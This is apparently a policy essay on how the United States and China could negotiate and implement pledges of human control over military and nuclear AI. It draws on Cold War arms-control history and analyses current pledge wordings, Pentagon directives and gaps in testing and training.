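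Suppose, for illustration, that the United States and China are considering four pledges, each stricter than the last. The first reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to a person. The second adds that a person must approve every major conventional operation. The third also requires each side to list the warning and planning systems the pledge covers, and the fourth lets the other side's experts inspect those systems. If American institutions would accept any pledge except the fourth, and Chinese institutions would reject any pledge that names their systems, the win-sets overlap only on the first two. An agreement that listed systems would fail in Beijing, even if the negotiators had got on well.

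Putnam defined ratification as any domestic decision, formal or informal, needed to endorse or implement a deal. By that definition, the PLA takes part in ratification even though it never votes, as do the American services and the companies that build their software. Putnam also distinguished *voluntary defection*, when a government chooses to break its word, from *involuntary defection*, when a leader wants to comply but cannot get the necessary support at home. If a PLA or American unit ignored a pledge, the other government would find it hard to tell which had happened.

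A small win-set, meaning that few deals would be accepted at home, makes agreement harder but can help a negotiator refuse a concession by pointing to domestic opponents. American presidents have long used the Senate this way. Trump has hinted at a different constituency, telling Fox News that he would not accept AI rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A Chinese diplomat can point to the PLA, but Xi cannot do so convincingly because he commands it and claims the final say on every military question.

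How many people must consent depends partly on the agreement's legal form. "Executive agreement" is an American category, so the Chinese entries below show the nearest equivalent.

| | Treaty | Executive agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding in international law** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Approval in Washington** | Two-thirds of the Senate | The president alone, or a majority in both houses of Congress | The president, or an official acting for him |
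| **Approval in Beijing** | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, once party leaders have decided | Usually the State Council, the government's cabinet, once party leaders have decided | Party leaders |
| **US–China examples on AI** | None | None | The Lima statement of 2024, the SI Dialogue and, if Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding |

American law gives presidents another reason to prefer political commitments. A 1961 statute bars any action that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, unless it is done by treaty or authorized by legislation. Richard Nixon asked both houses of Congress to approve the interim agreement on missile numbers that he signed with Moscow in 1972. The requirement does not apply to a statement that creates no legal obligation, so Biden could agree to the sentence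 in Lima, eleven days after his party lost the presidential election, without asking Congress.

Leaders can make a political commitment without a vote, but they still need the consent of the people who will implement it. A treaty on military AI would bring hearings, at which senators would ask the Joint Chiefs what the text meant for particular systems. The chiefs would have to agree on an answer, and would then be on record as having accepted the text. The Lima commitment did not require anyone to ask them. Legislation could partly fill this gap, and in June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement as the US military adopts AI. If such bills passed, they would bind the Pentagon whatever China did. China has no comparable public process, and a foreign government can seldom tell whether the PLA has consented to a promise or has only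 been told about it.

### Whether Xi's authority makes the mismatch unimportant

One objection to most of this is that it should make little difference which Chinese official negotiates with which American, because Xi heads the party, the state and the armed forces. The record supports this up to a point. The PLA would not discuss AI with the Pentagon, but in 2024 Xi, its commander, accepted a statement about AI and nuclear weapons, the subject on which armies are usually most secretive. Xi also allowed Zhang Youxia to speak with Biden's officials after the 17-month break. Trump has similar freedom on nuclear matters, and by late November he and Xi had met three times in 2026, with a fourth meeting expected in Miami in December. On this view, Bessent and He Lifeng only need to carry messages between the two leaders.

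Leaders have very little time for any one subject. At the September summit Trump and Xi also dealt with tariffs, coal, rare earths, fentanyl ingredients, Taiwan, Korea, Ukraine and shipping tolls in the Gulf. In Shenzhen they had an afternoon and a lunch. Neither leader can spend that time working out whether a program that ranks possible missile tracks is making a decision. Officials have to do that, and they need to understand the program and have the authority to bind the people who run it. Asia Society draws this lesson from Geneva, arguing that approval by leaders without institutions behind it "produces a channel, not a process". Two years after Lima, no official talks have turned the statement on nuclear weapons into anything more specific.

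How much the mismatch matters depends on what the leaders promise. Xi can keep a promise about the final decision to use nuclear weapons largely by himself, because that decision already belongs to him and a few colleagues, and he would need to tell the PLA almost nothing new. The understanding that Bessent described in Shenzhen is much more demanding, because major conventional operations run through the theatre commands and involve thousands of officers, many of whom use software that Xi will never see. Somebody would have to tell these officers what they may no longer leave to a machine, and neither the foreign ministry nor He Lifeng can do that.

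Before the Beijing summit, CNAS suggested that the leaders agree on principles for military AI and then order their militaries to work out the details in their recently revived talks, first for nuclear operations and later for conventional weapons. This would bring officers from both chains of command into the negotiation. It would also require the PLA to discuss a subject it twice kept off the agenda, and only Xi can order that.

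## How American and Soviet negotiators worked around military secrecy

American officials faced a similar mismatch in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union held between 1969 and 1979. Soviet diplomats had to bargain over missiles and bombers that their own armed forces would not describe to them. The talks still produced agreements in 1972 and 1979.

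Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, gave the frankest account of this at a conference on relations between Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev. Former officials of both governments attended the conference, which was held from 7 to 9 May 1994 at Musgrove Plantation in the US state of Georgia. Savranskaya and Welch (1994) prepared the transcript, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*.

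On the second morning, according to the copy in the National Security Archive, Dobrynin told the Americans that the foreign ministry had not known the names of Soviet weapons and had used the American ones. In his telegrams to Moscow, he called the Tu-22M bomber the "Backfire" because he had no Russian word for it. He once asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, whether the negotiators could visit a factory or an airfield to see what they were discussing, but secrecy made that impossible. Officers who privately explained things to him asked him not to tell anyone.

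Soviet diplomats' ignorance of their own military affected how they bargained. Moscow would instruct Dobrynin not to compromise on a point without telling him what it really wanted from it. The foreign ministry never discussed how or when the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons, so its diplomats compared missile numbers and insisted on equality. Dobrynin asked American officials some of his questions to learn about Soviet forces.

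He was speaking many years later, partly for laughs, and admitted to exaggerating. A diplomat also has an interest in saying that he did not know. But other evidence supports the main point. *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?*, a RAND Corporation study (Lambeth, 1990), found that before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the defence ministry and the General Staff had near-exclusive control of military doctrine and, to a considerable degree, of negotiating positions on arms control. Dobrynin blamed a gap in communication and did not accuse the generals of opposing the talks.

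### Officers on the delegations

Both governments put military officers on their negotiating teams. The American delegation to the first round, SALT I, had five senior members, according to its executive secretary's oral history, ADST's *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998). Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the delegation. Paul Nitze represented the Defense Department, and General Royal Allison represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other two were a State Department diplomat and a physicist, Harold Brown. Nitze and Allison each had their own staff and communicated directly with the Pentagon, so the armed forces heard about possible concessions in time to object.

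In SALT II another general, Edward Rowny, represented the Joint Chiefs for more than six years under three presidents. He told an interviewer for the US Army Corps of Engineers that he kept the chiefs informed and made sure the talks did not harm American security. He also learned enough to become a formidable opponent of the treaty, and in 1979 he retired from the army and testified against it.

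The Soviet team in Geneva included officers, diplomats and KGB officials. One of them, Yuriy Lebedev, was a military expert at SALT I and a delegate to SALT II, according to WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986). Biographical notes in the National Security Archive list Colonel General Anatoly Gryzlov of the General Staff as the defence ministry's liaison to the foreign ministry on disarmament. Dobrynin thought the Geneva team was very good, but said its members did not work together in the same way at home. He said the officers did not always tell the diplomats the whole story, and he could not say whether discipline prevented them or they did not know it themselves.

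The head of the Soviet delegation at SALT I, Vladimir Semenov, was a deputy foreign minister with limited knowledge of weapons. When Smith wanted to explore possible compromises informally, Semenov privately chose two of his staff to talk to Garthoff. They knew more than he did about some of the subjects, and he could disown anything they said. These conversations became an important part of the negotiation. Garthoff reported them to the whole American delegation, but some Pentagon staff still resented that civilians from two other agencies conducted them.

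Early in 1973 the Nixon administration removed Allison, who had cooperated closely with the diplomats, and most of the State Department and arms control officials who had worked on SALT I. Garthoff connects Allison's removal with the united front that Smith had kept among the delegates. An officer on a delegation can help by explaining the military's needs to the diplomats, but only while his superiors trust him.

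### Back channels between the leaders

Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, also negotiated with Dobrynin privately outside the delegations. Dobrynin found this back channel useful mainly for explaining a position before it was formally presented, and sometimes for settling a point without publicity. The channel brought disputes to Nixon and Brezhnev quickly, but it could not give Dobrynin information that the General Staff had withheld from him.

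Carter's administration dropped the arrangement in 1977. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told Dobrynin that the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, would be the main channel. That March Vance took two proposals to Moscow, one for deep cuts and one that built on the accord Brezhnev and Gerald Ford had reached at Vladivostok in 1974. The Soviet leaders rejected both, and Dobrynin could not remember such a harsh answer to a new administration in at least ten years.

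At Musgrove, Dobrynin partly blamed the missing back channel for Moscow's refusal. Brzezinski disagreed, because the administration had put the issues directly to Moscow through official channels. Brzezinski's view is largely supported by the testimony of Dobrynin himself, who said that Moscow had known for four months that deep cuts were coming, and that Carter's public support for Soviet dissidents had angered Brezhnev. A private channel might have softened the refusal but would probably not have prevented it.

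The talks recovered after two American officials, Leslie Gelb and William Hyland, reorganised the proposal over lunch. They put the limits agreed at Vladivostok into a treaty, the unresolved questions into a short-term protocol, and principles for later cuts into a third document. Each side could accept temporary terms on a sensitive weapon without conceding the point permanently.

### American numbers and the first Soviet data

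According to Dobrynin, the Soviet side never offered a figure for its own nuclear arms. It waited for the Americans to give one, then said yes or no, or sometimes adjusted it slightly. The method worked because the United States could count silos, submarines and bomber bases by satellite. Washington could therefore supply the figures for both sides, and the Soviet military only had to confirm a number it had not revealed itself.

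Counting weapons worked less well when the question was what a weapon was for. The Americans knew that the Backfire existed, but the two sides disagreed about whether it counted as a strategic bomber. Croker (2012) follows this dispute from Vladivostok to the Vienna summit of June 1979 and shows that it also divided American officials. At Vienna, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the "Tu-22M", which he noted Americans called the Backfire, was a medium-range bomber and that the Soviet Union would not give it intercontinental range. Carter had to rely on this assurance because the bomber's intended use could not be determined by counting.

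Dobrynin's "never" is too strong, because the SALT II treaty, which the two leaders signed at the same summit, came with an exchange of data. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 950 for submarine missiles and 156 heavy bombers. American intelligence probably learned little from these totals. The totals mattered because Moscow had for the first time put its own numbers into an arms control agreement, and the United States could compare them with its satellite observations.

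Fuller disclosure came eight years later with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It was the first treaty to provide for an exchange of full and detailed data on the weapons it covered, according to *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, a Russian analysis from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies. Moscow took 18 years from the start of SALT to go from confirming American figures to declaring totals and then to giving details.

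### The Big Five and the Little Five

The Soviet leadership also had to get its own institutions to agree on a position. In 1969 the Soviet Communist Party's Politburo created a commission, which became known as the Big Five, to supervise the negotiations. Savel'yev and Detinov, who took part in the commission's work, describe it in *The Big Five* (1995).

The Big Five consisted of heads or other very senior officials from five institutions: the party's Central Committee staff, the foreign ministry, the defence ministry with its General Staff, the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the weapons industries. Its first chairman was Dmitry Ustinov, then the party secretary for the defence industry and later defence minister. By the late 1980s it met in the office of Lev Zaikov, a Politburo member. The Online Archive of California's *Biographical File 1966-1999* lists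 one Central Committee official's notes, which cover several years of the meetings.

An interdepartmental working group operated below the Big Five. The Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* records its name as *Piaterka*, Russian for "the five", and English-language writers call it the Little Five. Specialists from the same institutions as the Big Five drafted the delegations' instructions there, and ministers or the party's leaders then approved them. Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation from 1989 to 1991 in the talks that produced the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), writes in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that agreeing on instructions in Moscow was as difficult as negotiating with the Americans.

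Any of these institutions could object to a proposal. Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya Antimissile defense*, recalls that as a Soviet diplomat he helped draft a note on missile defence, which Gromyko immediately signed and sent to the Central Committee. An uproar followed, and a senior scientist at the Military-Industrial Commission soon called him on the government telephone. The Five gave the industries and the armed forces a regular place to raise such objections before a delegation received its orders.

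One dispute that reached Gorbachev began at a meeting of the Big Five on 30 March 1990. The members had come to discuss how START should count the weapons on bombers, but they argued instead about whether the Soviet Union needed the treaty at all. Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for defence, was the most hostile. The members adopted compromise instructions, so Baklanov sent Gorbachev a separate opinion that the treaty would damage Soviet security. A few days later he cited a *Washington Post* article on Soviet concessions as further proof. Gorbachev overruled him and the talks went on.

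The Big Five gave Soviet diplomats a say in the decision but little new information. Dobrynin, who joined its discussions after he became a party secretary in 1986, said that it did the diplomats "a great service", but he also remembered the military stressing to everyone that it had all the knowledge. Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister who took part in the Five, knew only a little more than other diplomats. The Five's main achievement was securing the General Staff's consent in advance. In terms of Robert Putnam's two-level game, the Soviet institutions did much of their ratifying before the negotiators met.

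The Soviet military could give its consent without explaining its conditions. In October 1990 the two foreign ministers met in New York to settle the limits on the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. The Soviet military had added to the delegation's instructions a right to build new silos to replace those it eliminated, but had given no reason. When the chief American negotiator, Richard Burt, asked for one, Nazarkin guessed informally that accidents or political unrest might force the military to relocate missiles. Burt asked whether he meant Kazakhstan, where 104 of the missiles stood, and Nazarkin nodded. The ministers accepted the package.

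Within days the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, visited Moscow and asked his counterpart, Dmitry Yazov, why the Soviet Union wanted to replace the silos. Yazov said it had no such plans. This was true, because the General Staff only wanted to keep the option open, but Yazov had no arms control staff with him to explain the provision. Cheney went home and spread the allegation that the Russians had deceived the secretary of state, James Baker. Yazov and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had to send a joint letter to repair the damage. An agreement on military AI would face the same danger if a defence minister could not explain an exemption that his staff had requested.

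### Marshal Akhromeyev at the table

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev sent Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, to lead the Soviet side of the working group on military issues. The diplomats in the group, including the experienced negotiator Viktor Karpov, worked under him. Nitze led the American side. The Soviet record of their talks is in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986).

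Marshal Akhromeyev could explain a Soviet position with reasons that earlier negotiators had not known. Nitze proposed that each side keep at most 350 heavy bombers within a total of 1,600 missile launchers and bombers. Akhromeyev disclosed that the Soviet Union planned to have far fewer than 350, and asked to use the rest of the allowance for missiles. Nitze agreed within a few minutes.

On other points Akhromeyev had no more freedom than a diplomat. He told Nitze that Gorbachev had given him precise instructions to seek to halve each category of weapon, and that he would have to refer any other formula back to Gorbachev. They could not agree on missiles in Asia, and Akhromeyev proposed leaving the question for the two leaders to take up the next day. The summit produced no joint document, but Nazarkin says the working group's figures became the skeleton of START.

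Akhromeyev, accompanied by three generals, led the Soviet experts again in Washington on 9 December 1987, the day after the leaders signed the INF Treaty. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987) records the two sides' discussion of *throw-weight*, the total payload that a side's missiles can lift. The Soviet draft offered a unilateral statement that the USSR would halve its throw-weight, but the Americans wanted the treaty itself to cap both countries at the reduced level. Akhromeyev questioned them until he understood the idea, agreed to it, and sent it to a drafting group.

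He also showed why armies prefer to keep their plans secret. When the Americans asked for a limit of 3,300 warheads on land-based missiles, he said the Soviet Union would not exceed that number anyway, but objected to a limit with no equivalent for submarines. Ronald Lehman, an American negotiator, answered that the Soviet side should then have no difficulty accepting the limit. A diplomat who did not know the Soviet plan could not have given the Americans that argument.

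The two sides could not agree on the range at which an air-launched cruise missile should count as strategic. The Soviet Union wanted 600 kilometres and the United States 1,500. Akhromeyev defended his figure by citing the older SALT practice and the long range of the bombers themselves. According to Nazarkin, the Soviet Union also wanted 600 because its interceptor aircraft could reach only about that far. The dispute lasted until May 1990, when Baker accepted 600 in return for a Soviet promise to trust his assurance that a new American missile with an 800-kilometre range would never carry a nuclear warhead.

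A year later only a few technical problems remained, such as how different a missile had to be to count as a new type. Ministers met, with the deputy military chiefs present, but failed to solve these problems. On 4 July 1991, at the American ambassador's reception in Geneva, Nazarkin and his counterpart Linton Brooks agreed that the chiefs themselves would have to meet. Within days Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, and Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, settled the remaining points in Washington. The presidents signed START on 31 July.

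Akhromeyev deserves only part of the credit for the progress. He was there partly because Gorbachev wanted an agreement. Shevardnadze was also making the foreign ministry much stronger at the time, and civilian scholars were challenging the General Staff's monopoly on military advice. But the deputies understood the technical questions and still could not settle them, which suggests that an officer's rank mattered separately from these other factors.

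### The Moscow Treaty and the loss of experience

Russia no longer had such a system when it negotiated the Moscow Treaty of May 2002, in which the two countries promised to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Podvig (2002) found in *Who is in Charge?* that Vladimir Putin made almost every decision himself. The foreign ministry worked on the wording but had no authority over the substance. The defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, personally delivered the two main Russian concessions, but Podvig does not regard him as a representative of the uniformed military.

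The two sides also had a formal military channel, which seems to have had very little effect. Less than two weeks before the summit, when the text of the Moscow Treaty was almost final, a senior member of the Russian military delegation still believed that it would limit *upload potential*, which the final treaty did not do. Upload potential is the number of warheads that a country can remove from its missiles and later put back fairly easily. It was a central military question because Russian critics had objected to the large American upload potential under an earlier treaty, START II.

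Soviet diplomats in the 1970s lacked information that their generals had, and in 2002 a Russian officer did not know what his president had conceded. Podvig accepts that such a centralised process could reach a modest goal quickly, and the Moscow Treaty was short and required little of the armed forces. An agreement with detailed duties would have been harder to carry out if the officers responsible had misunderstood it.

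Russia does not seem to have rebuilt the Soviet process for coordinating arms control policy. *The General Staff's Throw-Weight* (2024), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, treats the Big Five and the Little Five as a model of a fully working process and finds nothing comparable for arms control in Russia today. The president's staff and the Security Council coordinate policy more generally, and the military's influence depends on how far it can monopolise information.

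CNA also warns that Russia could end up with a generation of officers who have never negotiated or implemented an arms control agreement. Expertise on nuclear planning remains in the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate, and the study advises American officials to take it as a sign that Moscow is serious if the directorate's officers attend any talks. Russian military writers have begun to consider that AI could transform nuclear deterrence, so an agreement on AI would need these officers too.

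### Which remedies could work with China

China has never negotiated limits on its nuclear forces with the United States, so it lacks even the experience that Russia is losing. But like the Soviet Union, it has a ruling party above both the diplomats and the generals. That makes the Big Five the most promising precedent, because its authority came from the party and it did not depend on satellites or on the kind of weapon under discussion.

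A Chinese version would need few new ranks or titles. Foreign minister Wang Yi, trade negotiator He Lifeng and Zhang Shengmin, the CMC's one remaining general, have all sat on the Politburo since Zhang joined it in October 2026. Xi could form a commission on military AI from these three, with a working group from the foreign ministry, the Joint Staff Department, the Rocket Force and the technical ministries. The working group would matter most, because Zhang made his career in discipline and He in economic policy. It would also have to record the reason for each exemption the PLA requested, or China could repeat Yazov's mistake.

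Officers could join the delegations even sooner if Xi ordered it. They should come from the Joint Staff Department or the Rocket Force, not the defence ministry, and Washington would have to add officers to Bessent's team too. A private channel between the leaders' aides already exists in practice, but it has the weakness Dobrynin described, which is that the aides can pass on only what they know.

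The American practice of supplying both sides' figures would work poorly for military AI. Satellite photographs can show how many silos a country has, but not whether a program in a command post ranks targets or only displays them. The United States could list functions, such as merging sensor data or recommending a response, and ask PLA officers which of them a pledge should cover. The PLA would then not have to name its systems, much as the Soviet military did not have to volunteer its numbers. But American negotiators could check Soviet confirmations against photographs, and they would have little to compare with the PLA's answers. An exchange of data on AI systems would have the same problem. A pledge of human control concerns how forces use a system, so it is closer to Brezhnev's assurance about the Backfire than to the declared totals in SALT II.

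The three-part design of 1977 would be easier to borrow. The two governments could put human control over nuclear launch in the main text and cover warning and planning systems in a protocol lasting two or three years. The PLA might accept a temporary rule on these systems even if it would refuse to discuss a permanent one, and software changes so fast that a permanent rule would soon need revision anyway.

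A Chinese negotiator like Akhromeyev would be much harder to find. His nearest counterpart was Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department until the purge of January 2026. After the accusations against Liu, few generals would want to concede anything to an American on their own judgement. Akhromeyev did not have to take that risk at Reykjavik, because he kept to Gorbachev's instructions and could refer open questions to him the next day. A PLA general could do the same at a summit, where Xi would be close enough to approve each concession.

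## How a pledge of human control becomes military orders

After two leaders agree on a sentence about human control, their staffs must work out from its wording which people and machines it applies to. Sensors, analysts and planners inform a decision to use nuclear weapons, a leader makes it, and command centres and launch crews carry it out. In the Lima statement of 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers only the leader's part.

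### What the different wordings cover

The United States, Britain and France had already promised more. In a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in August 2022, they committed themselves to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. "Informing" covers the warning centres and planning staffs, and "executing" covers everyone who passes on or carries out the order. However, each government can decide for itself that a particular step is not "critical".

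The Trump administration kept most of this language. In its May 2026 report to the NPT conference, it promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. "In all cases" sounds stricter than the 2022 text, but the new version drops the phrase about "all actions". A planner could read it as requiring a person at every step, or only one person somewhere in the process. France's report to the same conference referred to the 2022 commitment.

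The U.S. Congress set out its own wording in Section 1638 of the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The section, headed "Sense of Congress", states a policy but no procedure for carrying it out. Under its main sentence, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, AI should not weaken the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions ...". These conditions concern the weapons and the order, and hardly touch the information on which the president decides. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning.

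China's fullest public wording is in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. The government wrote that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This wording reflects negative control, and it fits the Chinese leaders' long habit of keeping warheads away from missiles. It is broader than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a program that sorts radar data may not count as a weapons system, and a leader can take ultimate responsibility for a decision without knowing how a machine influenced it.

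Russia told the NPT conference in 2026 that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its highest political and military leaders. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it accepted human control as an important constraint on military AI, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. The objection is reasonable, since two armies could promise "meaningful" control and in good faith do different things, but it also applies to Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role".

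Other nuclear powers have worded their pledges differently. Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, which suggests control by elected leaders. India said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. The plural "decisions" could include raising the alert level or moving warheads.

According to Bessent's account, reported by The Straits Times, the Shenzhen understanding covers major military operations as well as nuclear weapons, but calls only for a human to be "involved". Involvement is weaker than control, because an officer who only watches a screen is involved. The table below shows which steps each of the main texts covers.

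| | Informing the decision | Making the decision | Executing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US–British–French paper, 2022** | Yes, where critical | Yes, by implication | Yes, where critical |
| **Lima statement, 2024** | No | Yes | No |
| **Section 1638, US defence act for 2025** | Hardly | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |
| **Chinese white paper, 2025** | Unclear | Yes, as "ultimate responsibility" | Yes, for "relevant weapons systems" |
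| **US report to the NPT conference, 2026** | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| **Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026** | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| **Bessent on Shenzhen, 2026** | Unclear | Yes, for major operations | Partly, since AI should not be "autonomous" in major actions |

The five NPT nuclear powers therefore agree on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but on little else. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations.

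### From the president to the program office

A summit statement has no effect on American officers until someone in the Pentagon writes it into policy. Program offices must then put that policy into the requirements for new equipment, testers must check that the equipment meets those requirements, and commanders must write procedures and train people to follow them.

For weapons, the United States already has a policy that connects most of these steps. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires hardware and software verification, realistic testing, and training, doctrine and procedures suited to each system. The 2023 version came with a flowchart of go/no-go decisions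 and a working group to help weapons programs through the reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense at the time that the new version clarified the process without adding major new limits.

The directive applies to weapons, so it leaves out most of what informs a nuclear decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, its exclusions include cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. It does not cover a program that filters warning data or summarises intelligence. The Pentagon would need another document to implement the "informing" half of the American pledge.

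Trump's main order on the subject, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not fill this gap in public. Signed on 5 June, it requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which may deal with nuclear forces, but the public text mentions neither nuclear weapons nor any understanding with China. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor their operation and take corrective action. That describes a human on the loop, but a month earlier the administration had promised the NPT conference a human in the loop.

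The memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable for lawful use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places this accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This makes an order easier to give, because the president can tell a named commander to keep a promise. It also means that a unit's own superiors judge whether it complied.

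During procurement, program offices have to turn principles into requirements that a contractor can build to, and the evidence so far suggests that they do this unevenly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results, which GAO published in October. Most teams had taken at least first steps towards the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, but four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with them. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the tenets date from 2021, so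 program offices had had five years to write them into requirements.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The difference matters in a bureaucracy. An instruction on AI-assisted software development that took effect on 8 September 2026 is much more exact. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical code, and teams must record which models and versions they used. An auditor can then check whether anyone approved the change. The rule covers how people write software, not what the software later does in a command post, but it shows that the Pentagon can write a verifiable requirement for human control.

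The companies that supply AI models used to impose some limits of their own. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the dispute as part of the background to new bills in Congress. NSPM-11 also calls for contract clauses that prevent a company from disabling or changing a system without the government's approval. Any limit now has to come from the government itself. This has one advantage for a promise to China, because if the Pentagon fails to follow its own orders, it cannot blame a supplier.

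Testing and training both have gaps. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Directive 3000.09 has no specific testing protocols for AI. NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods. GAO has found that the Pentagon's general test policies do not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. NSPM-11 also calls for a national security curriculum on AI. The Pentagon division that helps teach the responsible AI guidelines was authorized to hire ten people, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026, and GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest.

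Unit-level procedures come last and may take the longest. The Cove, an Australian Army website, published five draft procedures for AI targeting in 2026 because formal doctrine did not yet include any. Australia, a US ally, follows American policy closely, so its officers face much the same question as American officers about what "appropriate" judgement means during a shift.

### What is public about the Chinese chain

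In China, a pledge would pass from Xi to the CMC, which could issue a regulation or an order to the services. The Joint Staff Department would presumably turn it into operating rules, and the Rocket Force would apply them to its bases and brigades. No CMC regulation on AI in nuclear command seems to be public. The white paper describes a national position for foreign readers and contains no instructions for warning officers.

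The PLA can also send instructions through the Party committees in its larger units, which make major decisions collectively and include both the commander and the political commissar. If Xi presented human control as a matter of party discipline, the committees could study the pledge, record a decision on it and hold officers to it. That might move a simple rule through the force faster than the American process, which needs a directive, a requirement and a test plan. But the committees' decisions are internal, and commissars know less about software than about political loyalty. This matters a great deal for a rule about how a program may merge sensor data, but hardly at all for a rule such as "an officer must approve every launch".

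PLA officers have received much more emphatic instructions to adopt AI than to limit it. Xi has called on them to speed up what the PLA calls "intelligentisation", its move to warfare based on AI and automation. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes this as a top priority of Xi and the CMC, and the PLA has linked it to goals for 2027 and 2035. American officers were also told, in a January 2026 memo, that the Pentagon would become an "AI-first" force. In both countries, officers have to weigh a short sentence about human control against detailed orders, budgets and deadlines that favour automation.

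Outsiders know least about the middle of the Chinese chain: what the PLA requires of its suppliers, how it tests their software, and what it teaches the crews. Chinese companies advertise some of the equipment. Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, describes early warning systems that a state-owned electronics group displayed at the Zhuhai air show in 2018. The group claimed the systems could combine information from many sources in real time and support "strategic counterattacks", but gave little technical detail. The recent corruption cases in Rocket Force procurement are another reason for caution, because officials who take bribes may accept equipment that doesn't meet the contract requirements.

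### An AI filter in a warning centre

AI could be useful at nearly every stage of NC3. It can sort and combine warning data, simulate an enemy's moves, compare options, match weapons to targets, guide the weapons and predict when equipment will fail. Yuan finds that the PLA is interested in AI for early warning, command and control, and decision-making, in both nuclear and conventional forces. Chinese analysts also warn that AI could shorten the time for decisions, produce wrong assessments from scarce or biased data, and give hackers a new way in. They add that it is hard to see how such a system reaches its conclusions. Using AI to filter signs of a missile attack raises many more questions about human control than using it to predict when a cooling pump will fail, and best shows how much depends on the wording of a pledge.

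Suppose an AI program receives satellite and radar readings before any officer sees them. The program discards readings it classifies as harmless, combines the rest and displays a summary that reports an attack, the number of missiles and where they are heading. Officers pass the summary up the chain of command, and a leader decides whether to launch.

The summary could mislead an honest and careful officer. In an invented example, satellites detect 100,000 heat signatures, one of which is a real attack. The program flags 99.9 percent of real attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless signatures. It will almost certainly flag the attack, but it will also flag about 100 harmless events. Any given alarm therefore has about a 1 percent chance of being real, although the manufacturer could truthfully say that the program classifies 99.9 percent of signatures correctly.

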